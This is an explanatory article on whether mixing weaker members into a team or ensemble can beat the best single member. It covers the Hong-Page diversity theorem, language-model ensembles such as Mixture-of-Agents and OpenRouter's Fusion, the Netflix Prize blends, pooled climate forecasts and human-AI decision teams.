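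According to Grim and colleagues, Page replied in 2015 that the missing premise is easy to supply, and he had already supplied it in his book. They also report Kuehn's 2017 argument that Thompson's other points do little to undermine how political theorists use the theorem. Some political theorists cite it as a reason to expect better decisions from democracy than from rule by experts. Romaniega objects that these theorists leave out several of the premises, and that the premises lead to the implausible conclusion that a large enough random group would always reach the right answer unanimously.

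### When skill carries over to new problems

Grim and colleagues repeated the original simulation on 1,000 random circles with groups of nine. The random group averaged 94.82 and the group of top solvers 92.53, and the random group won 97.6% of the time. But Grim and colleagues question whether the top solvers had any real ability. On one circle, all nine top solvers used the numbers 4 and 12, but none of the top solvers on the next two circles did. A high score on one random circle did not predict how a solver would do on another, so the top solvers owed their rank to luck.

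To make skill transferable, Grim and colleagues smoothed the circles. They gave random values to only some of the points and joined these with straight lines, which created slopes and valleys. The smoothing factor is the average distance between the points given random values. Solvers that did well on one circle now tended to do well on others of the same smoothness. When the factor was 6, nearly all the top solvers had 1 and 12 among their numbers. A step of 1 lets a solver climb a slope to its top, and a step of 12 can carry it across a valley.

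With numbers up to 12, the best group beat the random group once the smoothing factor was above 4. Its lead was consistent but small, at 76.0 against 75.6 when the factor was 6. Ability therefore matters more when skill carries over from one problem to another, which is what people normally mean by expertise.

This result has exceptions too. With a smoothing factor of 8, the random group won again when the solvers could have numbers up to 24. As a rough rule, random groups did better when the largest available number was at least three times the smoothing factor. Grim and colleagues think this is because the useful numbers make up a smaller share of a larger range, so a group of similar top solvers misses more of the possibilities.

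How a group worked together also mattered, although Hong and Page had reported that it didn't seem to. In what Grim and colleagues call a tournament, all members search from the same point and the group moves to the best solution that anyone finds. This favoured random groups more than taking turns did. Smaller groups favoured the best solvers, and groups that mixed top solvers with random ones often beat groups made up entirely of either.

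Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated two of Hong and Page's models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*. They concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that neither model gives reliable evidence of when it does.

### From the model to real teams

Mayo-Wilson compares the top-k rule to picking the fastest runners for a relay team. That is clearly right for a relay, but Hong and Page showed that picking the best individuals isn't right for every kind of team. Thompson's critique doesn't undermine this modest conclusion, because the simulation supports it without the theorem. Neither the simulation nor the theorem shows that a diverse group will usually beat a group of the best individuals, and the theorem doesn't cover a best group whose members are all different.

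The stronger claim has nevertheless reached AI research. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that breakthroughs are more likely to come from diverse teams of AI agents than from a single superintelligent one. They say Hong and Page proved that diverse groups can be expected to outperform groups of experts on sufficiently difficult problems. But the theorem has other premises besides difficulty, and Singer and Grim were among the researchers who found that the best solvers can win on difficult problems.

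AI agents fit some of the theorem's premises better than people do. Anyone can run as many copies of a model as they can afford, so Thompson's objection about copying applicants doesn't apply. However, a language model's answers vary, so a second copy may get past a point where the first got stuck. The "best" group in the theorem loses only because its copies all get stuck at the same point.

Language models can also violate the assumption that nobody makes a solution worse, since a model that revises another's answer may replace a right answer with a wrong one. The assumption is realistic only when the team can reliably compare the old solution with the new one and keep the better. For example, a team trying to make a program run faster can time each version and test that it still works. Without such a check, a weaker agent can make the team's answer worse, just as it can in a vote.

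## Several models, or repeated answers from the best one

Suppose three models answer a patient's question about a medicine. Two explain correctly what it treats but don't mention that it is dangerous in pregnancy. The third is wrong about what it treats but includes the warning. A vote would choose one of the first two answers and lose the warning. An aggregator writes a new answer, so it can combine the correct explanation with the warning. A model whose answers are worse overall can still improve the result.

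A weak answer can also do more damage to an aggregator than to a vote. In a vote among three, one wrong answer can't defeat two right ones that agree. But if the third answer invents a convincing side effect, an aggregator may copy it into the final text. The genuine warning also appeared in only one answer, so the aggregator can't tell which claim is true by counting and has to recognise it some other way.

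### Mixture-of-Agents

The best-known system of this kind is Mixture-of-Agents, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024. Six models each answer the question. Each model then receives the question and all six answers, and writes a new answer. After one or more rounds of this revision, a single model writes the final answer. None of the models needs extra training.

Wang and colleagues tested Mixture-of-Agents on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. A version of GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer and estimates which is better, and the score is a win rate adjusted for answer length. Six open-weight models together scored 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o, the best single model they listed. The strongest of the six, WizardLM, scored 51.3% alone.

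The aggregator seems to have done more than choose a good answer. The score was clearly lower when the same model only picked one of the six answers. The merged texts also tended to resemble the better answers more than the worse ones.

WizardLM wrote the best answers on its own but was not the best at merging answers. When it merged the six models' answers, the results scored 52.9%. Qwen1.5-110B scored only 43.9% alone but reached 61.3% when it merged the same answers. A weaker model can therefore be useful for merging answers even if its own answers add little.

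Wang and colleagues also tested whether the answers had to come from different models. With Qwen1.5-110B as the aggregator, answers from six different models scored 61.3%, and six answers from one model scored 56.7%. They concluded that different models contribute more. But 56.7% is also the score they report for Qwen1.5-110B as the source of the answers, so it was probably the model that gave all six answers. With WizardLM as the source, they report 63.8%, which is higher than the score for six different models.

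### Six answers from the strongest model

In February 2025, Li and colleagues tested this with the same six models and the same aggregator. Six answers from WizardLM scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for one answer from each model. They call the single-model version Self-MoA.

In their data, WizardLM scored 53.1% alone and the six models averaged about 37%, but the mixture still beat WizardLM by 6.0 points. Combining repeated answers from WizardLM gained 12.6 points, so the weaker models' answers took the place of better ones.

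The winning system still contained two models, because Qwen1.5-110B wrote the final text. Li and colleagues also tried using one model both to write the answers and to merge them, which produced much smaller gains. Merging four of its own answers raised one version of Google's Gemma from 76.7% to 78.5% and another from 72.4% to 75.0%.

A mixture should have a better chance when its members have different strengths. Li and colleagues therefore combined a general model, a code model and a mathematics model, and tested 13 mixtures of six answers. The general model always aggregated the answers. The table shows accuracy for each model alone and for some of the ensembles.

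| | General knowledge | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model alone | 66.2% | 36.3% | 53.8% | 52.1% |
| Code model alone | 60.9% | 49.5% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics model alone | 54.4% | 27.9% | 69.6% | 50.6% |
| Two answers from each | 67.9% | 42.9% | 64.4% | 58.4% |
| Three code, three general | 68.2% | 42.9% | 62.4% | 57.8% |
| Three code, three mathematics | 65.8% | 47.0% | 67.3% | 60.0% |
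| Six from the best model for each subject | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% | 62.7% |

Six answers from the best model for a subject beat every mixture on that subject, but choosing that model requires knowing which subject a question belongs to. Without that knowledge, the best single choice is the code model, which has the highest average. Six answers from it averaged 59.7%. Eleven of the 13 mixtures did worse, and two did better by 0.17 and 0.35 points, differences small enough to be due to chance.

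Both winning mixtures paired the code model with the mathematics model, which has the lowest average accuracy of the three. Three answers from each of these two models averaged 60.0%. Replacing the mathematics model with the general model, the second most accurate, lowered this to 57.8%, so choosing the two models with the highest average accuracy would have given a worse result. This may be partly because the general model's knowledge was already available through the aggregator.

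The mathematics results also show that a weak aggregator can lower accuracy. When the general model merged six answers from the mathematics model, accuracy was 68.4%, slightly below the 69.6% that the mathematics model achieved alone.

### How much diversity makes up for lower quality

Li and colleagues then varied both the mixture of models and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. This gave them about 70 sets of six answers on each of the three tests. They measured quality by the average accuracy of the answers and diversity by the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct answers in a set. The score is 1 if all six answers are the same and 6 if they have nothing in common.

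A regression on these experiments estimates how much each factor matters when the other stays the same:

| | General knowledge | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from one standard deviation more quality | 2.6 points | 4.5 points | 4.7 points |
| Gain from one standard deviation more diversity | 1.8 points | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Diversity needed to replace one standard deviation of quality | 1.4 | 3.2 | 1.7 |

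Diversity helped on all three tests, but quality helped more. The exact rates depend on the mixtures that Li and colleagues tried. The Vendi score also counts differences between answers whether or not those differences are useful, so two different mistakes raise it just as a mistake and a correct answer do.

Giving more weight to the better members when measuring quality raised the share of variation that the regression explained from 77% to 90% on general knowledge, but lowered it from 76% to 67% on mathematics. Li and colleagues suspect that the aggregator caused this difference. It was the strongest of the three models on general knowledge and could favour the better answers, but it was too weak at mathematics to recognise them.

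In another experiment, Li and colleagues varied only the second model. They merged 30 answers from the general model in small batches, then added answers from another model. Adding a model that was as accurate as the general model on the general-knowledge test raised accuracy by about 2 points. Adding the code model, which was about 5 points less accurate on that test, lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

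### Three models against three samples

Chen's experiments of June 2026 separate the effect of unequal accuracy from the effect of using different models. Across all 455 possible trios of fifteen models, the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member on a hard multiple-choice test, and 2 points less accurate on a mix of easier tests. Kim's audit of random trios, described earlier, found similar results.

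Chen then used only six models of more similar accuracy, from 74% to 86.5%, and compared three different models with three answers from the best one. The different models now scored 2.7 points higher on average. They also scored higher in each of 60 random divisions of the data, by 1.0 to 5.0 points. The correlation between errors was 0.80 for repeated answers from the same model and 0.42 for answers from different models.

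A simple model shows how this result fits with Li and colleagues' findings. Suppose that on a share ρ of yes-or-no questions, three voters are always all right or all wrong together, and on the rest they are independent. If each voter has accuracy p, the correlation between their errors is ρ, and the vote's accuracy is

ρp + (1 − ρ)(3p² − 2p³)

If each answer is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three repeated answers from one model, with a correlation of 0.80, is right 81.9% of the time. A vote of three different models with a correlation of 0.42 is right 85.6% of the time, but this 3.6-point advantage disappears if the different models are only 76.4% accurate. Less correlated errors can therefore make up for a few points of lower accuracy here. Using many of Chen's 455 trios, or the six models on AlpacaEval, instead of the best model meant giving up far more than that.

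On competition mathematics, where different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, the advantage fell to 2.0 points and was not statistically significant. Chen therefore considers it supported in only one setting.

One of Li and colleagues' results seems to contradict it, but the difference is small enough that it could easily be chance. They took two models with nearly equal accuracy on general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B (66.4%) and Qwen2-7B (66.2%), and had Qwen merge the answers. Six answers from Llama gave 71.3%, and three from each model gave 70.7%, a difference of about 16 questions out of 3,000. The Llama ensemble also used both models, since Qwen merged its answers. The only ensemble that used one model for everything was six answers from Qwen merged by Qwen, and it did worst, at 69.0%.

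### Replacing a strong member with a weak one

An ensemble can also keep one written answer and discard the others. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compared this method with merging and voting. It used 42 open-ended tasks, including software design, summaries, ethics and creative writing. Three models each wrote an answer, and a panel of three other models compared the answers in pairs to choose the best. The researchers then measured how often judges preferred the final answer to a single answer from Claude Opus, with 50% meaning the two were equally good.

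The judges who chose the answers also produced the first set of scores, so the researchers repeated the scoring with two independent judges.

| Members | How the final answer was produced | Original judges | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Judges chose | 92.9% | 72.6% |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 | Judges chose | 81.0% | 61.1% |
| Opus three times | Judges chose | 51.2% | 50.0% |
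| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 | Members voted | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet merged them | 17.9% | 31.2% |

Surprisingly, replacing GPT-5.4 with Haiku, a much weaker and cheaper model, raised the win rate by about 12 points with either set of judges (top two rows). It also cut the cost by 60%. But the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and they say it needs replication.

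They propose that a weak answer makes the best one stand out by contrast. Their own formula shows what this would require. Let M be the average quality of the team's answers and O the average quality of the best answer to each task. Let s be the judges' skill, where 0 means choosing at random and 1 means always choosing the best. The chosen answer's expected quality is then

sO + (1 − s)M

If a single model has quality B, between M and O, the team beats it when s is greater than (B − M)/(O − M). For example, if B is 80, M is 76 and O is 84, s must be above 0.5. If a weaker member lowers M to 72 and leaves O at 84, the judges need a skill above 0.67. Replacing a strong member with a weak one therefore makes the judges' job harder, unless it also raises O or s.

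Contrast could raise s, but it is not obvious why it would. The judges can easily rule out a poor answer, but they must still choose between the two good ones. If they always rejected Haiku's answer, the team would in effect be Opus and Gemini, whose best answer can't be better than the best from Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.4. If the improvement is real, either Haiku sometimes wrote the best answer, or the judges often chose GPT-5.4's answer when another was better.

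The experiment didn't include a team of only Opus and Gemini, which would have helped to separate these explanations. Maryanskyy and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't measure how easy the answers were to tell apart. The swap also changed the mix of developers. Two of the three members now came from Anthropic, as did one of the original judges. DeepSeek's model was the only original judge that didn't share a developer with any member, and its preference for the team rose by just 3.6 points, from 59.5% to 63.1%.

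Merging did so badly in this experiment that the result seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that merging beat choosing. The result may partly reflect which model wrote the final text, because Sonnet merged the answers, and the merged answers competed against one written by Opus, a more capable model. Wang and colleagues also used the same model for merging and choosing, whereas here one model merged and a panel of three chose.

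### Asking the question in different ways

When one model answers the same question repeatedly, its answers vary only by chance. Another way to get variety is to give the model several versions of the question. Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite yes-or-no questions in three ways. They compared two votes, one among a single model's answers to the three versions and the other among three models' answers to the same version.

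With OpenAI's models, voting across versions scored 1.35 points below the ensemble's best member on average, and voting across models scored 3.73 points below it. With Meta's Llama models, voting across versions scored 11.12 points above the best member, and voting across models scored 10.53 points below it. Rosales and Miret conclude that different interpretations are more useful than different models.

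The Llama result is hard to accept. On one dataset, Llama 2 answered the three versions correctly 9.1%, 6.6% and 8.1% of the time, yet the vote reportedly scored 53.8%. A vote can be right only if at least one of the three answers is right, which could happen on at most 23.8% of the questions, the sum of the three scores. The votes must therefore have been scored differently from the individual answers. Scores far below 50% on yes-or-no questions also suggest that many answers contained no clear yes or no, which the researchers counted as wrong.

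The comparison with the best member also leaves out the simplest alternative, asking the original question once. With this method, GPT-4 scored 80.4% on one dataset and 74.9% on another. Voting across rewritten versions of the question lowered these scores to 77.9% and 69.7%, but raised the score on the third dataset, of medical questions, from 68.5% to 81.8%. Rewriting can clarify a question, but it can also change its meaning.

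### The credit for additional answers

Kim's October 2026 experiments use the four-condition test of aggregators described earlier and show how much the apparent value of using several models depends on what they are compared with.

On 100 questions that require facts from several documents, the aggregator was 9.3 points more accurate when given answers from two different models than when given two copies of one answer. Most of that gap arose because showing an answer twice lowered accuracy by 8.3 points compared with showing it once. Answers from two models gave only 1.0 point more accuracy than a single answer, and 3.0 points less than letting the aggregator answer alone, though neither difference was statistically clear.

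Kim then compared weaker and stronger sets of three members on 200 questions from another test, FRAMES, with the same aggregator.

| Aggregator receives | Weaker members | Stronger members |
|---|---|---|
| No answers | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| One answer | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| One answer copied three times | 38.8% | 58.7% |
| Three separate answers | 41.5% | 62.0% |

With the weaker members, three separate answers beat three copies but did worse than one answer or none. With the stronger members, three separate answers beat all the alternatives, and copying helped instead of hurting. An exploratory breakdown suggests that the aggregator gives repeated answers more weight, even though the copies add no information. Copying a wrong answer lowered accuracy by about 9 points among the weaker members, and copying a right answer raised it by about 6 points among the stronger ones.

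Kim's aggregator normally saw only short final answers, so it couldn't use a good argument from an answer with the wrong conclusion. The results may therefore understate what an aggregator can do with full texts, although showing it the members' explanations brought no clear improvement in Kim's tests.

The stronger set scored 62.0%, only 0.5 points more than its best member, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored alone in a separate run with slightly different settings. The two runs aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that using Gemini by itself could have produced most of the gain over the aggregator's own answer.

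### Searching with several models

A system can decide what to try next after seeing each result, instead of collecting all the answers at once. In 2025, the company Sakana AI introduced AB-MCTS, a search method that does this. *Wider or Deeper?* (2025) describes how it works with one model. At each step, the method asks the model either to write a new answer or to improve an earlier one, whereas ordinary repeated sampling only asks for new answers. AB-MCTS uses feedback on the answers so far to estimate which option is more promising.

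A second version also chooses which model to call. According to VentureBeat, it starts by trying the available models about equally, then calls those that do well on the problem more often. Nobody has to know in advance which model is best, and a weak model soon gets fewer calls if its results are poor.

Sakana AI combined o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that were then very difficult for AI. Its *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* reports that the three together did much better than any one alone. The combination found correct solutions to more than 30% of 120 puzzles, according to Neurohive's *TreeQuest Framework*. In one case, o4-mini's solution was wrong, but the other two models used it as a hint and reached the right one. A vote or a router could not have used the wrong solution this way.

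The comparison shows results for each number of calls, so extra calls alone don't explain the advantage. But it counts a puzzle as solved if any attempt is right (an oracle score). A user who has to submit one answer would also need a reliable way to choose it.

### The claim that combined models will always win

In June 2026, Trask predicted that a combination of models will from now on always beat the best single model. Trask argues that different models make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out, and that a better single model just becomes a better member of the combination. The main new evidence came from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models.

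OpenRouter's Fusion system sends a question to several models that can search the web. A judge model lists where their answers agree, conflict or leave gaps, and another model call writes the final text. In *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, Thomas reports results on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks. A model grades the answer to each task against about 39 criteria.

| Models that answered | Score |
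|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% |
| Opus 4.8 twice, merged | 65.5% |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, merged | 67.6% |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, merged | 68.3% |
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, merged | 69.0% |

Some readers objected that Fusion simply uses more computation on each question, and the table largely supports them. Merging two Opus answers scored 6.7 points higher than a single Opus answer. Using GPT-5.5 for one of the two answers added another 2.1 points, so about three quarters of the gain over Opus alone didn't require a different model. Thomas also attributes a meaningful part of the improvement to the merging step. Even the 2.1 points may not come from diversity, because GPT-5.5 alone was slightly better than Opus alone and the table has no result for two GPT-5.5 answers.

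The comparison that matters most for Trask's claim is also missing. Fable and GPT-5.5 together beat Fable alone by 3.7 points, but Thomas gives no score for two merged Fable answers. If merging helped Fable a little over half as much as it helped Opus, two Fable answers would do equally well. (The Fable scores also leave out seven tasks that its content filters blocked.)

Gemini scored more than 13 points below both Opus and GPT-5.5, yet adding it to them raised the combined score by 0.7 points. This doesn't show whether a third answer from Opus or GPT-5.5 would have helped more. *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026) describes an earlier version of the test, with Opus 4.7, in which adding Gemini didn't help. The score went from 66.0% to 65.9%, rising 2.4 points on academic research and falling 2.7 on general knowledge. With only 100 tasks across ten fields, differences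 of this size in one field may be noise.

The two versions also report different gains from merging cheap models' answers. In May, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 63.8% when merged, almost 22 points above the best of the three. In June, the same three scored 64.7% with Opus merging their answers, 4.4 points above DeepSeek, the best of them. The gain shrank mainly because DeepSeek's own score had risen from 40.6% to 60.3%.

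Trask's argument doesn't depend entirely on using different companies' models. Trask says that combining several trained versions of the same model also almost always improves accuracy, and mentions merging Opus with itself as a cheaper way to match Fable. But a company with the best model can merge that model's answers too. Combinations of different models will then stay ahead only if a different model's answer adds more than another answer from the best one. Opus 4.8 was the only model merged with itself on this test.

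## Evidence from film ratings, seasonal forecasts and medical diagnosis

Most experiments on combining language models are recent, and many use only a few hundred questions. Researchers have also studied blends of film-rating predictors, pools of climate models, and people working with AI. Adding weaker members has improved results in all three, but for different reasons.

### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006, the film-rental company Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could cut the error of its recommendation system, Cinematch, by 10%. Contestants received about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, and had to predict 2.8 million hidden ones. Netflix scored the predictions by their root mean squared error. It used half of the hidden ratings, the quiz set, for a public leaderboard and the other half, the test set, to decide the winner. Cinematch's error on the quiz set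 was 0.9514 stars, so the target there was 0.8563. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three teams, won in 2009.

The winners used several layers of stacking. The last layer was a weighted sum of predictions, with weights that could be negative. Choosing the best weights requires knowing how each set of predictions varies with the true ratings, which contestants couldn't see. Töscher, Jahrer and Bell (2009), in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, explain how the team got round this. If x is a prediction and y is the true rating, then

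(y − x)² = y² + x² − 2xy

Calculating the weights requires the average of xy. Contestants could calculate it because they knew the other three averages: the first from the leaderboard score, the second from the published variance of the ratings, and the third from their own predictions.

The table shows how the error fell. The 2008 scores come from *The BellKor 2008 Solution to the Netflix Prize* (2008) and *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Prize 2008* (Töscher and Jahrer, 2008).

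| Predictions | Quiz error | Improvement on Cinematch |
|---|---|---|
| The average rating, for every film and customer | 1.129 | none |
| Cinematch | 0.9514 | – |
| BellKor: blend of 3 results (2007) | 0.8793 | 7.6% |
| BigChaos: one model alone (2009) | 0.8788 | 7.6% |
| BellKor: blend of over 100 results (2008) | 0.8643 | 9.2% |
| BellKor and BigChaos together (2008) | 0.8616 | 9.4% |
| Winning blend of about 820 results (2009) | 0.8554 | 10.1% |

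Individual models also improved, and by 2009 a single model could match BellKor's three-result blend from 2007. Töscher and Jahrer's team, BigChaos, attributed the progress to both better individual methods and better ensembles.

### What the weak predictors added

Some predictors in the winning team's collection were very poor. One had an error of 1.1148, barely better than predicting the average rating every time. Neighbourhood models, which predict a customer's rating of a film from their ratings of similar films, were less accurate than the best methods, but Töscher and colleagues found that they worked very well in an ensemble. They often trained these models on another model's errors, so the new model learned what the first one had missed.

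To find out how many predictors they needed, Töscher and colleagues started with all of them and repeatedly removed the one that contributed least. They needed only 18 to reach the 10% target. Eleven of these were themselves blends, and the other seven were individual predictors with errors between 0.8914 and 0.9317. They kept the one with an error of 0.9317 while removing hundreds of others, including one with an error of 0.8752, because the blends already contained most of the useful information from the more accurate predictors.

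The seven individual predictors together lowered the error by only about 0.0002, which was just enough to reach the target but too little for any viewer to notice. Weak predictors contributed more than this overall, because the eleven blends also contained many of them.

From late 2008, BigChaos trained its predictors one after another and stopped training each one when it most improved the blend with all the earlier ones, instead of when it was most accurate alone. In large ensembles, this often meant training a model for longer than was best for its own accuracy. *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) describes a similar effect. One of Koren's neural networks had an error of 0.8928 after 90 rounds of training and 0.8949 after 140, and the final blend included both versions.

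Bell, Koren and Volinsky had already recommended seeking "substantially different approaches, rather than refining a single technique" in their 2007 report, as quoted in *BellKor algorithm overview* (2008). Koren found that fine-tuning one predictor added nothing of real value to the blend. But in the last 30 days of the contest, his team judged that even a new and accurate predictor was unlikely to make a difference, so they worked on better ways to combine the existing ones.

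### The cost of 820 predictors

BellKor's 2007 entry combined 107 results. The blog post *BellKor ensemble for recommendations* (2007) objected that such a blend was hard to explain, hard to apply to other problems and likely to overfit.

The winning blend overfitted only slightly. Its error was 0.8554 on the quiz set and 0.8567 on the test set. About 0.0009 of the difference arose because the test set was slightly harder. The remaining 0.0004 is about the amount of overfitting Töscher and colleagues had estimated after using a method that shrinks the weights towards zero.

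Complexity was a more serious drawback. Even the list of 18 is more complicated than it looks, because one of its blends combined 1,149 small neural networks. For some other predictors, the team had to train 34 copies of a model on a cluster of 34 computers. Yet the 2007 blend of three results had already achieved three quarters of the final improvement, and Bell, Koren and Volinsky wrote that far fewer than 107 results were necessary. The other 800 or so predictors were worth having because a million dollars depended on the last few tenths of a percent, but such small improvements are rarely worth so much outside a contest.

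### Pooling overconfident climate models

A seasonal forecast might give the chance that next summer will be warmer than normal. Forecasters estimate this chance by running a climate model many times from slightly different starting conditions. If 14 of 20 runs produce a warm summer, the forecast is 70%. But every run shares the model's flaws, so the runs tend to be more alike than they should be. This makes the forecast overconfident, and it might give a 95% chance to outcomes that happen only 70% of the time.

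Forecasters can reduce this problem by pooling the runs of several models, either weighting the models equally or giving more weight to those that have done better. The pooled runs are more spread out because the models have different flaws.

*Can multi-model combination really enhance the prediction skill of probabilistic ensemble forecasts?* (Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller, 2008) uses simulated forecasts with different levels of skill and overconfidence to explain how a pool that includes less skilful models can beat the best one. The pool could beat the best model only if the individual models were overconfident. In that case, even adding a poor model could help. If the models were well calibrated, meaning that their forecast probabilities matched how often the events happened, the best model did better alone.

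To see why, suppose that warm and cool summers are equally common, and that one model predicts correctly 70% of the time and another 65%. Each model has an overconfident version, which always gives its pick a 95% chance, and a calibrated version, which gives its pick a chance equal to the model's accuracy. The table shows the mean squared error of these probabilities, counting what happened as 1 and what didn't as 0. The weaker model either makes independent errors or copies the stronger model's picks with a random eighth of them reversed.

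| | Overconfident | Well calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Better model alone | 0.273 | 0.210 |
| Weaker model alone | 0.318 | 0.228 |
| Average, if the weaker model is a noisy copy | 0.270 | 0.214 |
| Average, if the weaker model's errors are independent | 0.206 | 0.205 |

The noisy copy adds no information to the better model. Averaging the two still improves the overconfident forecast slightly, because they sometimes disagree and their average is then a less extreme 50%. Averaging makes the calibrated forecast worse, because that forecast has no overconfidence to reduce.

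In the bottom row, adding a weaker model with independent information improves even a calibrated forecast, as the two-model threshold derived earlier implies. The condition found by Weigel and colleagues therefore doesn't apply to averaging in general. But the improvement is only 0.005, compared with 0.067 for the overconfident forecast. Most of the apparent benefit of pooling here comes from correcting overconfidence, and recalibrating the better model alone would reduce its error from 0.273 to 0.210.

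Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller (2009), in *Seasonal Ensemble Forecasts*, compared pooling models with the simpler alternative of recalibrating a single model. They found that neither was always better, and that the best approach was to pool the models first and then recalibrate the pool. The example suggests why recalibration should come last. When two calibrated models with independent errors favor the same outcome, their average gives it a 67.5% chance, but it occurs 81% of the time. The pool is therefore too cautious, and recalibrating it would lower its error from 0.205 to about 0.194.

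### People who receive AI advice

When a person works with an AI system, either can be the weaker member. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments provided 370 effect sizes, expressed in standard deviations. A positive number in the table means the combination did better than what it was compared with.

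| Combination compared with | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, when making decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
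| The better of the two, when creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People usually did better with AI than alone, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that when the AI is more accurate than the person, the person can improve just by always following its advice, which raises the question of why the person is needed.

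Adding a weaker AI to a stronger person helped, but adding a weaker person to a stronger AI did harm. This difference probably has more to do with who made the final decision than with people and AI themselves. The person made it in over 95% of the systems, so when the AI was stronger, the weaker member was usually the one combining the two judgments.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a study by Cabrera and others. In both, the AI was right 73% of the time. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% when they saw the AI's answers, so they would have done better to accept every answer. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

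Results varied widely between the experiments behind these averages. The average for creating content is based on only 34 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero, although it differed significantly from the average for making decisions in a statistical test. Vaccaro and colleagues think people and AI might do better by dividing a task than by both attempting all of it, but only three of the experiments assigned them separate parts in advance.

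### Counting the same evidence twice

People can misuse even accurate advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) separates the value of what an AI adds to a person's knowledge from the harm done by using its advice badly. It studies correlation neglect, the mistake of treating the AI's advice as independent when it partly rests on evidence the person has already used.

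For example, suppose a doctor and an AI read the same X-ray and each conclude that the odds of a fracture are 4 to 1. If they had independent evidence, and a fracture was as likely as not before they read the X-ray, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, or 94%. If they both relied on the same shadow in the image, the odds would still be 4 to 1, or 80%, and a doctor who multiplied them would be overconfident. This is the same double counting that the negative weight removed in Granger's example of two forecasters.

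Practice might help people use advice better. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study gave people about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included any such feedback.

With feedback, people and the AI together did on average 0.12 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone. Without feedback, they did 0.17 worse, though neither result was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its advice, with an average gain of 0.30 with feedback and an average loss of 0.31 without it. None of the experiments gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so Berger and colleagues can't show that feedback caused the difference. But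 their results suggest that the 2024 average partly reflects how briefly people had worked with the AI.

### Pairs that a fixed rule combines

With a statistical combiner, nobody has to decide when to trust advice. The person and the AI judge each case separately, and a fixed rule combines their answers. The rule is fitted to past cases where the correct answer is known. According to *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024), such a team can beat both its members only if each member tends to be more accurate when more confident and the members make different errors.

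*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) tested how large the accuracy gap could be. The researchers distorted 1,200 photographs at four levels, and 145 people sorted them into 16 categories such as cat, oven and bicycle, rating their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks did the same task, each in four versions adapted to the distortion to different extents. The researchers then combined pairs of answers and confidence scores.

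The correlation between a person's scores and a network's was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Combining a person with a network could therefore help more than combining two people or two networks, as long as neither was too weak.

The theory behind this result resembles the formula for averaging two forecasts. Let h and m be the person's and the network's abilities to tell the right category from the wrong ones, and let ρ be the correlation between their scores. If both sets of scores are equally noisy, the ability R of the best combination satisfies

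R² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²)

where all three abilities are in standard deviations of the noise. For two equally able people, this becomes 2h²/(1 + ρ), with ρ now the correlation between people.

Steyvers and colleagues count a mixed pair as a success only if it beats both a pair of people and a pair of networks. With correlations of 0.33 for mixed pairs and 0.62 for pairs of people, a network needs at least 79% of a person's ability for the mixed pair to beat two people. On a 16-category task where people are right 80% of the time, the network must be right about 64% of the time. If its scores were uncorrelated with people's, 36% would be enough.

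It is much easier for a person and a network together to beat the better of the two than to beat a pair of people. As with averages, the best combination improves on a more accurate person at almost any accuracy gap, though it may have to give the network a negative weight. A network can therefore help a person even when a second person would help more.

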